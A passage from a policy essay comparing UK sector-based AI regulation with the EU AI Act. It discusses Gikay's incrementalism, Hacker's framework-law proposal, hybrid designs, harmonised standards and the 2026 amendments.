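The Airlock and the FCA's schemes help firms work within existing rules, but the AI Growth Lab, which the government proposed in October 2025, would sometimes change the rules. A company could apply for a temporary licence to test a promising product while the lab relaxed or modified particular regulations that hindered it. Officials would supervise the trial and could stop it. If the trial went well, the government could make the changes permanent. Ministers suggested trials in healthcare, transport, professional services and advanced manufacturing.

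The government took evidence on the plan until 2 January 2026, including on whether a central body or the individual regulators should run the lab. The consultation did not suspend any rules. A regulator can usually change its own guidance, but it cannot set aside an Act of Parliament to allow a trial, so the lab's most distinctive feature depends on legal powers to modify legislation.

The lab would produce evidence before the government permanently changed a rule, which is sensible. But the evidence would be lopsided, because companies would apply when a rule was too strict for them, and nobody would apply to find out whether a rule was too weak.

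Ministers have defended the wider approach mostly in general terms. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued before the inquiry recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) that existing law applies to AI as it does to any other technology. By September the emphasis had moved towards security. He told the Commons business committee that the "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people, and that the government was examining how "existing institutions" and the regulatory framework needed to respond.

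### Gikay's case against fixed lists

The theory behind the UK approach has come from scholars rather than ministers. In *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism* (2024), the legal scholar Asress Gikay argues that the approach is a form of incrementalism, an idea the political scientist Charles Lindblom developed in the 1950s. Lindblom thought that officials facing a complicated problem rarely had the information or mental capacity to design a complete solution, so they did better to take small steps and learn from them.

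For AI, Gikay takes this to mean that each sector should have its own rules, and that regulators should use existing law where they can and tighten it when they have evidence of actual harm. He also wants the rules to be easy to change. He cites studies that defended gradual change in American financial and environmental regulation, and a study of nanomaterials in the EU, which found that stretching existing law can work if legislators amend it as needed. That condition matters for the UK, where ministers have been slow to legislate.

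He objects to the AI Act mainly because it classifies systems as high-risk in advance, based on lists of uses and product laws. Risk depends on where and how people use a system, so he expects any such list to include some harmless systems and leave out some dangerous ones.

Delivery robots are his example of a system the Act could regulate too strictly. A robot in a warehouse follows set routes and meets few surprises, while the same robot on a city street has to deal with cars and pedestrians. But whether it falls under the law on motor vehicles, on quadricycles and similar light vehicles, or on machinery depends on technicalities such as whether it has a seat, how many wheels it has and whether it can exceed 25 kilometres an hour. If the relevant law requires an outside body to assess it, the AI Act classes it as high-risk in both places, even if it is kept away from the public or has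 a fail-safe.

Gikay's example is weaker than it looks for delivery robots with seats, because the EU's vehicle laws, not the AI Act, set most of the requirements for them. It works better for ordinary seatless robots, as long as machinery law requires an outside assessment. Even then, the indoor robot may not be as harmless as Gikay suggests, because a heavy robot can injure a warehouse worker. He is right that the two settings differ and that this route into the high-risk class doesn't account for the difference.

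Another kind of system that the Act misses, according to Gikay, is AI that forecasts how many migrants will arrive in a region. Border authorities may use the forecast to prepare food and shelter, or to intercept boats. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers tools that assess the risk posed by an individual migrant, but a regional forecast does not assess individuals. Data protection law may not apply either, since the forecast can rely entirely on data about conflicts and natural disasters.

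The software banks use to detect money laundering could single out customers by race, religion or national origin. The Act lists some profiling tools used by the police or on their behalf, but Gikay concludes that this software falls outside the list because banks use it to meet their own legal duty to report suspicious payments. He says the same of AI that audits a company's expenses. As a warning of the harm bad financial data can cause, he cites the Post Office scandal, in which faulty software led to the prosecution of more than 700 branch managers.

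The Post Office case is an awkward example for him. Its Horizon software was a conventional accounting system, so it would probably have fallen outside any AI law, whether the law used a list or a general principle. The prosecutions also took place in the UK, where existing institutions failed to stop them for years.

Lists can also be hard to apply. Gikay cites a study of about 100 business AI systems in which the German organisation appliedAI could not tell, for 40 per cent of them, whether they were high-risk. He adds that a system's classification could affect people's chances in court, because the Commission had proposed a liability law that would give extra help to people harmed by high-risk systems. The Commission has since withdrawn that proposal, so this point no longer applies.

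### How well the Act can correct its list

The Act has two ways of correcting mistakes: the Article 6(3) exemption for minor or preparatory work, and the Commission's power to amend the list and adjust the conditions of the exemption. Gikay acknowledges both but argues that the Commission can add only uses within the eight existing areas and may lack the political will to act. He adds that Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. He considers the exemption too narrow to solve the problem, and notes Amnesty International's warning that letting firms assess themselves creates a "dangerous loophole".

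The reply works for one of his main examples, is doubtful for another and fails for the third. Migration is already one of the eight areas, so the Commission could add migration forecasting if it found the risk comparable to that of the uses on the list. Anti-money-laundering software would be harder to add, because it would have to fit under law enforcement or access to essential services. Neither mechanism covers the delivery robot, because both apply to the list of uses in Annex III and the robot enters the high-risk class through product law.

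The delay is a less serious objection. Six months for a new use to pass scrutiny is slow if a dangerous product is spreading, but flexible rules do not help much if nobody changes them. The UK government said in its 2023 white paper that it expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators, and ministers still had not introduced one in late 2026.

Gikay also predicted that the Act would be difficult to change once it had passed, partly because of the message that retreat would send. Roberts and colleagues went further, writing that revisions like those made during the negotiations would no longer be possible. Both predictions were too pessimistic. The 2026 amendments entered into force about eight months after the Commission proposed them. They loosened the Act by narrowing what counts as a safety component and tightened it by banning nudifier apps. But the EU needed a full legislative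 procedure to make these changes, and a regulator can revise its own guidance faster than that.

Gikay would replace the closed list with a general test, under which AI uses "likely to adversely affect public interest" would be high-risk. The law would give examples, but other uses could also qualify. He bases this on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that the UK kept in amended form after Brexit. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for any processing of personal data likely to create a high risk, and gives three examples, including large-scale monitoring of public places. Regulators can publish further examples. Under Gikay's proposal, courts would settle disputes about what counts as high-risk.

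Such a test would cover the migration tools, the bank software and the robot on the street, and could leave out the warehouse robot. As Gikay words it, the test would be very broad, since almost any widely used system could harm the public interest in some way. He accepts that it would be partly subjective and relies on guidance to make it workable.

The migration example also complicates his argument that closed lists reflect a failure of foresight or a misjudgement of risk. By his own account, the European Parliament noticed the gap in 2023 and proposed adding forecasting tools, but legislators considered the risk and left them out of the final law. A general test would let a regulator or judge decide differently, which will appeal to people who think the legislators were wrong and worry those who think legislators should make such choices.

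Gikay argues for a stronger version of the UK approach than the one the country has. He says the government takes flexibility "to the extreme" by leaving regulators free to ignore the principles, and he wants a legal duty to apply them, with a central authority to oversee the regulators. He refers to a "UK AI Act" that would create such an authority, but it was a bill that Parliament had not passed.

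### Waiting for evidence of harm

The most contentious part of incrementalism is its requirement for evidence of actual harm. Gikay defends it with the example of live facial recognition, in which police cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. An independent review of six trials by London's Metropolitan Police between 2016 and 2019 found a success rate of 19.05 per cent, or eight confirmed matches out of 42. Campaigners cited results like this to call for a ban. Gikay replies that by the end of 2023, after seven years of use, UK police had not wrongly arrested anyone because of a false match. Officers checked the alerts before acting on them, which kept the technology's errors from leading to wrongful arrests.

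This is a good argument against banning something on its error rate alone. A system that usually raises false alerts may still be worth having if someone checks them before acting. But wrongful arrest is a narrow measure of harm. In February 2024, police in London stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, after a false match. They questioned him and asked for his fingerprints before letting him go. Gikay's count would not include this stop because Thompson was not arrested. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects to cameras that scan people's faces in public without their consent, an objection that applies even if the system is perfectly accurate.

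Evidence about facial recognition is also unusually easy to gather, because both the police and the person stopped know when the police have stopped the wrong person. A rejected job applicant, or a worker whom software has flagged for discipline, may not know there is anything to report. The committee found that people are often unaware of AI that affects them, and that its harms can spread very quickly and on a huge scale. If so, regulators who wait for complaints will receive too few of them, and will receive them late. For incrementalism to work, somebody has to keep records and tell people when a system is assessing them, and these are among the duties the AI Act imposes in advance.

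Gikay partly answers the worry that sector rules never reach the developer. Police forces have equality duties, so they want facial recognition that treats groups alike, and companies test their products in order to sell to them. He points out that shops using the same technology have no such public duty, which is why he would regulate them differently. This commercial pressure works when the customer is large and well informed, as a police force can be, but less well when a small employer buys from a technology giant. The human rights committee found that powerful developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to customers like that.

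### What several regulators can do better than one

Several regulators can try different methods at once. The FCA launched its first regulatory sandbox for financial technology companies in 2015. The data protection regulator later set up its own, and regulators around the world copied the idea. Roberts and colleagues treat this as evidence that giving many bodies responsibility for AI encourages new methods. It is reasonable evidence, although a sandbox's popularity with firms does not show that it protects the public.

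Gikay adds that several regulators are less likely to all fail at once. If one body enforces all the rules and falls under the influence of the companies it oversees, or adopts a bad policy, the damage extends across the economy. With separate regulators, a mistake by the financial regulator doesn't prevent the medicines agency from getting the same issue right. Dividing the work does create some inconsistency and overlap.

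Gikay takes American privacy law as a warning. Congress passed separate statutes for video rentals, driving licence records, children's websites and credit reports, and left different agencies to enforce them. Businesses liked the gaps between these laws, and enforcement was weak. He thinks the UK can avoid this because its regulators share a set of principles and would have a central body to coordinate them. The white paper planned central functions, including a register of AI risks across the economy and a team to look for new ones. Roberts and colleagues thought these sounded promising but found little detail about their resources or structure. In 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that there was still no single body coordinating AI regulation. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in the committee's press notice that no country had an approach "fit for purpose", and he did not present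 the EU's approach as the answer.

The UK's constitution gives sector regulation another advantage. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are largely responsible for health and education, while the UK Parliament is responsible for data protection. A single AI law for the whole country would have to rest on powers that Westminster has kept, win the consent of the other legislatures or override them. Leaving AI to existing regulators postpones that dispute. It doesn't settle it, as Roberts and colleagues observe, because Scotland's plans put more weight on ethics and Westminster's on innovation, and a hospital AI system can involve both governments' powers.

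Their greatest concern is that ministers might weaken the regulators on whom the approach depends. They describe how the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, began in 2018 with a mandate to publish recommendations that ministers had to answer. The government also planned to make it independent by statute. By 2021 the Centre described its job as working with organisations that wanted its help, and the plan for independence had disappeared from its documents. Depending on willing partners gave it a reason not to tell them things they didn't want to hear.

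Roberts and colleagues also reject the assumption that lighter rules necessarily bring more innovation. In 2023 they predicted that weak checks would cause scandals, which would make the public distrust AI and organisations reluctant to use it. Two years later, witnesses to the human rights inquiry also called the approach "deregulatory" and warned that it could leave the public further disenfranchised, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*.

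The UK has been slow to strengthen its regulators, but it has made some progress. The government set up a Digital Markets Unit in 2021 to deal with the market power of the largest technology companies. Roberts and colleagues found that the unit was still waiting for legal powers two years later, and Parliament granted those powers in 2024.

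## The case for combining the two

Supporters of a hybrid want a general law to set the duties that make sense in every field, such as keeping logs, and specialists to set the rules that depend on the field, such as how often a system may be wrong. They disagree about which rules belong in the general law and how much power existing regulators should keep.

### Hacker's argument and how it developed

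In his 2023 chapter, Hacker called the AI Act a step in the right direction but thought its shortcomings could hold back AI technology. He proposed a hybrid strategy that stressed agility and safe harbours as ways to make compliance easier. He also wanted immediate work on protocols for regulating access to high-performance AI systems, including potentially open-source ones.

Agility and safe harbours are hard to combine because agile rules change quickly, while a safe harbour helps a firm only if it lasts long enough for the firm to build a product around it. One way to have both is to keep a broad duty in the statute, put the safe harbour in a code, and give firms notice before the code changes. British workplace safety law does roughly this with its approved codes of practice.

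In a 2024 study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Hacker found several problems where the AI Act overlaps with other EU laws. An online platform that adds generative AI may have to assess similar risks under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Carmakers have to fit driver-assistance systems into existing rules on product safety and liability. In healthcare, contradictory requirements and an already strained approval system could delay software that diagnoses cancer.

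Hacker thought the Act handled one overlap well. Under Article 17(4), a bank that follows EU rules on internal governance has also met most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system. He thought the Commission could create similar safe harbours for other sectors through implementing rules, or national supervisors could do so through guidance, largely without amending the Act.

### The AI Act as a framework law

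In *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) proposed turning the EU's AI Act into a framework law for products that already have their own safety rules. A framework law sets requirements that other laws must then work out in detail.

The Act already treats cars, aircraft and other transport this way. They are listed in Section B of Annex I, and EU legislators are supposed to write the Act's requirements into each sector's own law when they next update it. Companies that make Section A products, such as medical devices, must comply with both the Act and the product law. Hacker and his co-authors saw no good reason for the distinction and wanted to move those products to Section B.

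Under the change, a company that sells diagnostic software would need a single assessment, under medical device law. EU legislators would first have to update that law to add any AI Act requirements it lacks. The authors give 2 August 2028 as an example deadline. Based on their interviews and a workshop, they expected the additions to mainly concern human oversight. The bodies that already assess medical devices would check the software, and the existing medical device authorities would enforce the rules. If legislators missed the deadline, the AI Act would automatically go back to applying directly to medical devices.

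The automatic return is well designed because delay, which usually helps whoever wants fewer rules, would bring back the full AI Act. Its effect depends on what counts as an update. If a short amendment on human oversight were enough, it could release a whole sector from the Act's duties on training data and logs. Someone would have to check each update against the Act, but the most obvious candidate, the Commission, would often have drafted it.

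The proposal is now easier to carry out. When it was made, the Act's duties for these products were due to start in August 2027, a year before the deadline, so a sector could have gone without AI-specific rules in between. The 2026 amendments moved the start to 2 August 2028, which would close that gap.

The best argument for leaving detail to specialists comes from the Act's requirement for "an appropriate level of accuracy". If 10 of every 1,000 patients have a disease, software that labels everyone healthy is 99 per cent accurate but misses every sick patient. Doctors need to know its sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). Improving one often worsens the other, and the right balance depends on how serious the disease is and how harmful late treatment would be. Medical device law already deals with this by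 requiring clinical evidence and benefits that outweigh the risks. In their October 2025 white paper, Hacker and colleagues suggested changing "accuracy" to "appropriate performance", which would let each field choose suitable measures.

Hacker and colleagues would also take credit scoring and insurance off the Act's high-risk list, arguing that financial regulators already require banks and insurers to validate their models and manage the risks. If these uses stay on the list, they want a provision like Article 17(4) to cover all of the Act's requirements. Article 17(4) does not currently cover monitoring after sale, incident reports or documentation, and no comparable provision covers a bank's duties on risk management, data and human oversight.

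I would be surprised if consumer groups accepted this part readily.

Financial rules exist largely to keep banks sound, and a model can predict defaults well while treating some group of borrowers unfairly. Hacker and his co-authors similarly observe that accuracy doesn't show whether a credit model discriminates. They propose updating financial law wherever the AI Act goes further. The safety of the change therefore depends on those updates, which would have to protect the applicant as well as the bank.

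For employment, they propose a separate directive on AI at work. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, and the treaty excludes rules on "the rights and interests of employed persons" from that power. They think this puts some of the Act's worker protections at legal risk. The argument is strongest for the duty to tell staff about high-risk systems, because that is plainly a rule about workers. A directive based on the EU's social policy powers would avoid the problem, and the Commission would have to consult unions and employers before proposing it.

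A directive could also remove a contradiction between two EU laws. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, but the Platform Work Directive, which covers jobs such as food delivery, has no such exception. In the white paper, Hacker and colleagues propose keeping the current rules in force until the new directive replaces them.

EU legislators have not gone this far. In a 2026 law, they kept recruitment and credit scoring on the high-risk list but amended the EU's machinery and civil aviation regulations. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the AI Act, gives the law's full title.

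### Common rules with a code for each sector

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, proposed a hybrid for the UK two years before Hacker's chapter. Its report *Regulate to innovate* (Farmer and Parker, 2021) drew on two expert workshops and the institute's own research to advise the government on its upcoming white paper. Farmer and Parker argued that AI raises the same general problems in every industry, such as who is accountable for a system that acts without human control, but that the specific questions vary. They found no existing regime, in finance, medicine or any other field, that could cover all of AI without substantial changes.

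Farmer and Parker proposed that Parliament pass AI-specific rules that apply in every field, with a central function overseeing how they are developed and carried out. Each regulator would then have to write a code of practice for its own sector. They also wanted more money for regulators, formal arrangements for sharing skills and intelligence, and possibly new powers. Because regulators would not see every harm, Farmer and Parker suggested stronger protection for the journalists, whistleblowers and outside auditors who might find harms first.

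Suppose the statute gave people a right to challenge any significant decision made with AI. The financial regulator's code could direct borrowers to the Financial Ombudsman Service, while healthcare regulators would have to create a new route for patients. No regulator could decide that the right did not apply in its field. The 2023 white paper similarly combined common principles with sector regulators, but without a statute.

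The design works less well where a sector has no regulator. In recruitment, for example, an equality regulator with little knowledge of hiring software might have to write the sector's code. The central function could write it instead, but it would then start to look like a regulator itself.

In the institute's later study, *New rules?*, Smakman and Davies (2024) compared how the UK regulates medicines, financial services and carbon emissions, using case studies they commissioned from experts in each field. They concluded that AI regulators would need independence, money and statutory backing, and that voluntary schemes were no substitute for public oversight backed by enforcement powers. They would keep AISI and the white paper's central functions but give them a legal basis. They accepted that none of the three fields closely matches AI. For instance, a medicine's composition stays the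 same after approval, while an AI system can change with new data.

### Sector regulators under a statutory coordinator

Other proposals change less of the existing law and focus on the regulators. According to Brunel University London's *New study*, the central authority Gikay proposes would have strong statutory powers to coordinate enforcement across sectors. It could help regulators apply his general test of risk consistently.

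Lord Holmes has put a version of this into a bill. Holmes (2025) explained that its first clause would create an AI Authority to monitor how well the whole regulatory framework works and how regulators apply its principles. The bill would also place some duties directly on businesses that develop or use AI, such as appointing an AI officer. In February 2026, Holmes (2026) again called for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI Bill". He introduced his as a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without the government's support.

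A University of Hertfordshire study supports the case for coordination. *UK AI Governance at a Crossroads* (Unver and Odusola-Stevenson, 2025) examined healthcare, education and legal services and found that regulators applied the white paper's principles inconsistently and differed in their capacity to enforce them. It proposed minimum statutory duties for regulators, a lead authority to coordinate them, and clearer lines of accountability. Three sectors are a small sample, but they differ enough to suggest that the problem is not confined to one weak regulator.

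A hybrid system would have to settle what a coordinator can do when a regulator disagrees with it. Britain has already tried using the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which could not compel regulators to act. A committee on public standards rejected a new AI regulator because it would "inevitably overlap" with existing ones, as Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”* reported. The committee preferred a central body that would find gaps in regulation and advise regulators, and it backed the government's plan, later dropped, to make the centre independent by statute. A coordinator would at least need the power to demand information from regulators and to publish its findings without a minister's permission.

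Supporters of this design also disagree about what regulators should try to achieve. Lord Harper, a member of the government that wrote the white paper, told the Lords in June 2026 that existing regulators should adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation, according to Parallel Parliament. He opposed a single AI regulator. But Smakman and Davies found that giving regulators secondary goals such as innovation or competitiveness could weaken safety work without much public benefit. Their evidence deserves some weight because it comes from medicines and finance, the two fields where the UK approach to AI looks strongest. A new duty to apply AI principles might achieve little if it conflicted with an older duty to promote growth.

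### One AI bill and one regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September 2026. Its report contains 20 formal recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The committee wants an AI bill that gives full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human rights treaty that the UK has signed but not ratified.

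The bill would sort AI systems by risk, with light requirements for software that helps people shop or plan a party and heavier ones for riskier systems. The committee wants broad principles in the statute and the detail in codes of practice, which are quicker to update.

The committee suggests banning subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, with a public consultation to settle the list. It would also prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including any with "the capacity to evade effective human control". The EU has no comparable ban, because the prohibitions in the AI Act concern what people do with AI or what a system produces, and none depends on how capable a system is.

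Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. This is stricter than the AI Act, which lets most providers of systems listed in its Annex III assess themselves. Everyone in the supply chain would also have to take reasonable steps to prevent unacceptable risks, with heavier duties for those who have more influence over the system or whose systems could do more harm. The committee thought the AI Act could be a useful starting point for these duties, which the UK would adapt.

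People would have a right to know when a system that significantly affects them is in use, and to a clear explanation of its purpose. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for automated decisions under data protection law. It warns that having a person in the process is not enough by itself, since an official who approves every recommendation within seconds provides no safeguard.

A single independent regulator would take complaints, monitor harms, write codes, set transparency requirements and punish breaches. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had heard from the equality, data protection and communications regulators in February. According to the transcript, AI fell within all three regulators' remits, but none of them focused solely on it. Support for a new body extends to the government's own side. In the Lords debate in June, a peer questioning "my own Government" asked whether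 ministers accepted the case for an AI oversight body, according to Westminster Brief.

The committee's design combines risk levels and bans like those in the EU's law with broad principles and flexible codes like those in the UK's approach. It would stop being a hybrid if the same body wrote the codes, approved the systems and punished breaches in every sector. The medicines regulator would then have no distinct role in AI rules for medical software, and the country would have a general law like the AI Act, but with more flexible wording. The design would remain a hybrid if the new regulator had to share those jobs, for example by leaving the medicines regulator to write the medical code and approve medical systems. Workplace safety law divides enforcement between regulators in this way.

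### How the designs compare

The proposals differ most in who writes the detailed rules. Only Hacker makes safe harbours central to his argument, so for the other proposals, the last column shows where one would most likely fit.

| Design | What binds | Who writes the detail | Who enforces | What could earn a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework law: Hacker and colleagues | The AI Act's requirements, written into each sector's law | EU legislators and standards bodies | Sector authorities, with AI Act authorities for other uses | Following harmonised standards; for banks, following financial governance rules |
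| Common rules and codes: Farmer and Parker | AI rules that apply in every sector | Each regulator, in a code | Existing regulators, with central oversight | Following the regulator's code, if the statute gave it that effect |
| Statutory coordinator: Gikay, Holmes, Unver and Odusola-Stevenson | Duties on regulators to apply shared principles, plus existing law | Sector regulators | Sector regulators, coordinated by a central authority | Whatever each sector's law already offers |
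| Single regulator: Joint Committee on Human Rights | An AI statute with bans, prior approval and supply-chain duties | The AI regulator, in codes | The AI regulator | Prior approval, depending on the statute |

Who writes the detail matters for safe harbours too. A firm that helps to write the test it must pass has a reason to make the test easy, so Smakman and Davies recommend that regulators and independent bodies lead the development of such tests. A safe harbour could also be limited so that it protects a firm from fines but not from having to withdraw a dangerous product, or so that it lapses when the firm learns that the approved procedure has failed to prevent harm.

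### Whether a hybrid has the costs of both systems

The main objection to combining the two systems is that firms might have to pay to comply with both a general AI law and their own regulator's rules, and explain the same product twice. The public might not benefit either, since a general law is slow to change and separate regulators can still contradict one another.

Hacker's own work supplies good evidence for this. The AI Act already applies on top of sector law, and the companies that he and his co-authors interviewed complained about the overlap. They report that N26, an online bank, estimated the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and its existing risk rules at about 90 per cent. Some rules also seem to conflict, which a company can't solve by hiring more compliance staff. Medical device law requires clinical evidence before a product gets its CE mark, while the Act appears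 to expect the mark to come first.

Supporters of a hybrid reply that these costs arise when lawmakers add one law to another without deciding which takes precedence. A hybrid can instead let compliance with one law count towards compliance with the other. When a bank uses its existing governance procedures to satisfy the AI Act, it avoids building a second system, and the Act still covers what financial law leaves out. Keeping the two approaches separate doesn't avoid overlap either. A British lender that uses AI already answers to the financial, data protection and equality regulators, even without a general AI law.

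This reply works for a well-designed hybrid, but designing one takes a lot of effort because legislators have to compare the AI law with each sector's law, duty by duty, and do so again when either changes. Article 17(4) is the most successful example that Hacker found, and it covers only part of one requirement. Civil society groups in the same interviews accepted that general and sector rules should fit together, but saw this as a later step. One interviewee feared that "simplification" was often a cover for weakening protection. That risk is real when legislators remove a general duty first and promise the sector rule for later, so the automatic return to the AI Act is an important part of Hacker's design.

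The objection applies to some of the British proposals more than others. A coordinator would cost firms little because most of the new duties would fall on regulators, although the AI officers in Lord Holmes's bill would add some expense. Sector codes would be cheap to follow if complying with one also satisfied the general statute, but expensive if firms had to show compliance with each separately. The Joint Committee's design carries the greatest risk of duplication. Unless the statute made one body responsible for approval, a company selling diagnostic software could need the AI regulator's approval after passing the checks medical device law already requires.

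The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would add more layers of regulation. It wants five approaches to work together, including targeted regulation, a duty on developers to prevent harm, and a framework of digital rights. It recognised the problem this creates and asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

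## How far each system already contains the other

The AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to private standards bodies and much of its enforcement to existing industry regulators. The UK already applies data protection and equality law to AI in nearly every field. If both systems are already mixed, a call for a hybrid is vague until its supporters explain what each system lacks.

### Who writes the AI Act's technical rules

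The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and well documented, but it does not specify how to measure accuracy or what a good record of training data contains. As in other EU product law since 1985, the detail comes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, write the standards for AI. They set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the Act. The Commission sent them a formal request in 2023 and a revised one in 2025. It described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Experts on the committee draft the standards, while seven Commission officials observe without a vote. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law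 and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once a standard is published, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A provider can prove compliance some other way, but that usually takes more work.

In October 2026 the Commission announced the reference to EN 18286, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. If a company that sells recruitment software follows the standard, authorities will presume that its quality management system is adequate, but the company will still have to show separately that its rankings are accurate and its training data representative. This presumption of conformity is a limited safe harbour,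 so the AI Act already contains the device at the centre of Hacker's hybrid.

Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must ask for standards that help a firm comply with the AI Act and its own sector's product law together. A high-risk system also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and its declaration of conformity covers them.

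### Regulated self-regulation

The legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier calls the Act's model "regulated self-regulation". In *The EU AI Act and the Normative Challenge to Regulate Emerging Technologies*, she objects that it leaves important questions to providers, deployers and private standards organisations, without effective public oversight or participation by the people affected.

The model is closer to co-regulation than to self-regulation, because the duties are binding and the Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a weak standard. The European Parliament or a member country can also object after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

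But the Commission's power over standards is mostly a veto. It told the Ombudsman that it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the drafters followed the proper procedure and the result meets the law's requirements. Some technical choices about AI are also political. A standard on bias might require a recruitment company to compare the shares of men and women that its software shortlists, or the shares of qualified men and women that it wrongly rejects. Narrowing the gap on one measure can widen it on the other, so whoever chooses the measure partly decides what fair hiring means.

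Large companies have the most influence over such choices. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) explains that standards work is slow and highly technical, so most participants come from multinationals that can pay teams of experts. Charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. JTC 21 can also adopt international standards, over which European groups have even less influence. The standards bodies' own guidelines keep legal compliance out of their texts, so these bodies have confined ethics and fundamental rights to technical reports that set no requirements.

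According to the European Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to it in 2025 that big technology companies had prevailed in drafting the standards, and that the Commission had not required the standards bodies to publish who sat on the committee or whose interests its members represented. In August 2025, a few weeks after the complaint, the Commission department in charge told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

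The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission (2026) reply. Two days later, the Ombudsman asked for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Ruschemeier's complaint about participation therefore seems stronger than the one about oversight. The Commission does review the standards, but the public cannot easily find out who wrote them. The rules may change, since the Commission has proposed a new law on European standardisation. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the technology group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

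### Sectors with their own arrangements

Lewis and his co-authors point out that the Act sets rules for AI as a single technology but relies on authorities organised by sector to enforce them. In Ireland they counted ten agencies and departments that enforce the product laws in Annex I, and nine more bodies that protect fundamental rights, an arrangement similar to the UK's collection of regulators.

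Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, the authority that supervises a bank normally also enforces the Act when the bank uses a high-risk system in its financial services. A lender that scores borrowers with AI therefore answers to its usual supervisor, as it would to the FCA in Britain, but the EU supervisor also enforces AI-specific duties.

For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, the AI requirements come from sector law, and few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly.

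| Field | Where the AI requirements come from | Who normally enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The AI Act | National AI authorities |
| Credit scoring by banks | The AI Act | Financial supervisors |
| Medical devices, toys and lifts | The AI Act, alongside product law | The product's existing authority |
| Machinery | Machinery law, which must reflect the AI Act | Machinery authorities |
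| Aircraft | Aviation law, which must take the AI Act into account | Aviation authorities |

Machinery is in the table because the Digital Omnibus moved it from Section A to Section B. The European Union justified the move by the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation and by the specific nature of the machinery sector. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must cover the main duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, data and human oversight, as well as quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act and receive the same presumption of conformity.

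This is close to the framework law that Hacker and his co-authors proposed, but it lacks their safeguard of returning automatically to the AI Act if a deadline is missed. The Omnibus does not specify what happens if the Commission is late, though some duties would still apply. The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour, and such systems must record data on their safety decisions. But a manufacturer might have no specific duty to check its training data for bias. Under the change, Gikay's warehouse robot can still count as high-risk, but the detailed duties will come from the law on machines, which somewhat weakens his complaint that the Act ignores context.

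The aviation changes are looser. The original AI Act required the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when making certain aviation rules, such as those on airworthiness. The Omnibus extends this duty to more of the EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, including the parts on aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The duty covers only AI used as a safety component and has no deadline. The Commission need only take the requirements "into account", which leaves it room to depart from one that does not suit an aircraft, while machinery rules must "reflect" the AI Act. Aviation regulators have long experience of certifying software, so the extra freedom is probably reasonable, but it makes the protection harder to predict.

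More sectors may partly follow. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it can limit for Section A products because the laws covering those products protect people at least as well. A maker of AI-equipped lifts could then avoid doing some checks twice. The Commission cannot reduce the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can block its decision.

Moving machinery also had a side effect in the UK. The Machinery Regulation is in Annex 2 of the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps some EU product law in force in Northern Ireland, according to a memorandum from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026). Requirements modelled on the AI Act should therefore become law for machines in Northern Ireland without Westminster deciding to regulate AI.

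### Data protection law in the UK

UK data protection law applies to almost any organisation that uses information about identifiable people. It still largely follows the GDPR, so UK organisations have much the same basic duties as those in the EU. They must have a lawful reason to use personal data, keep the data accurate and secure, and assess the impact of processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

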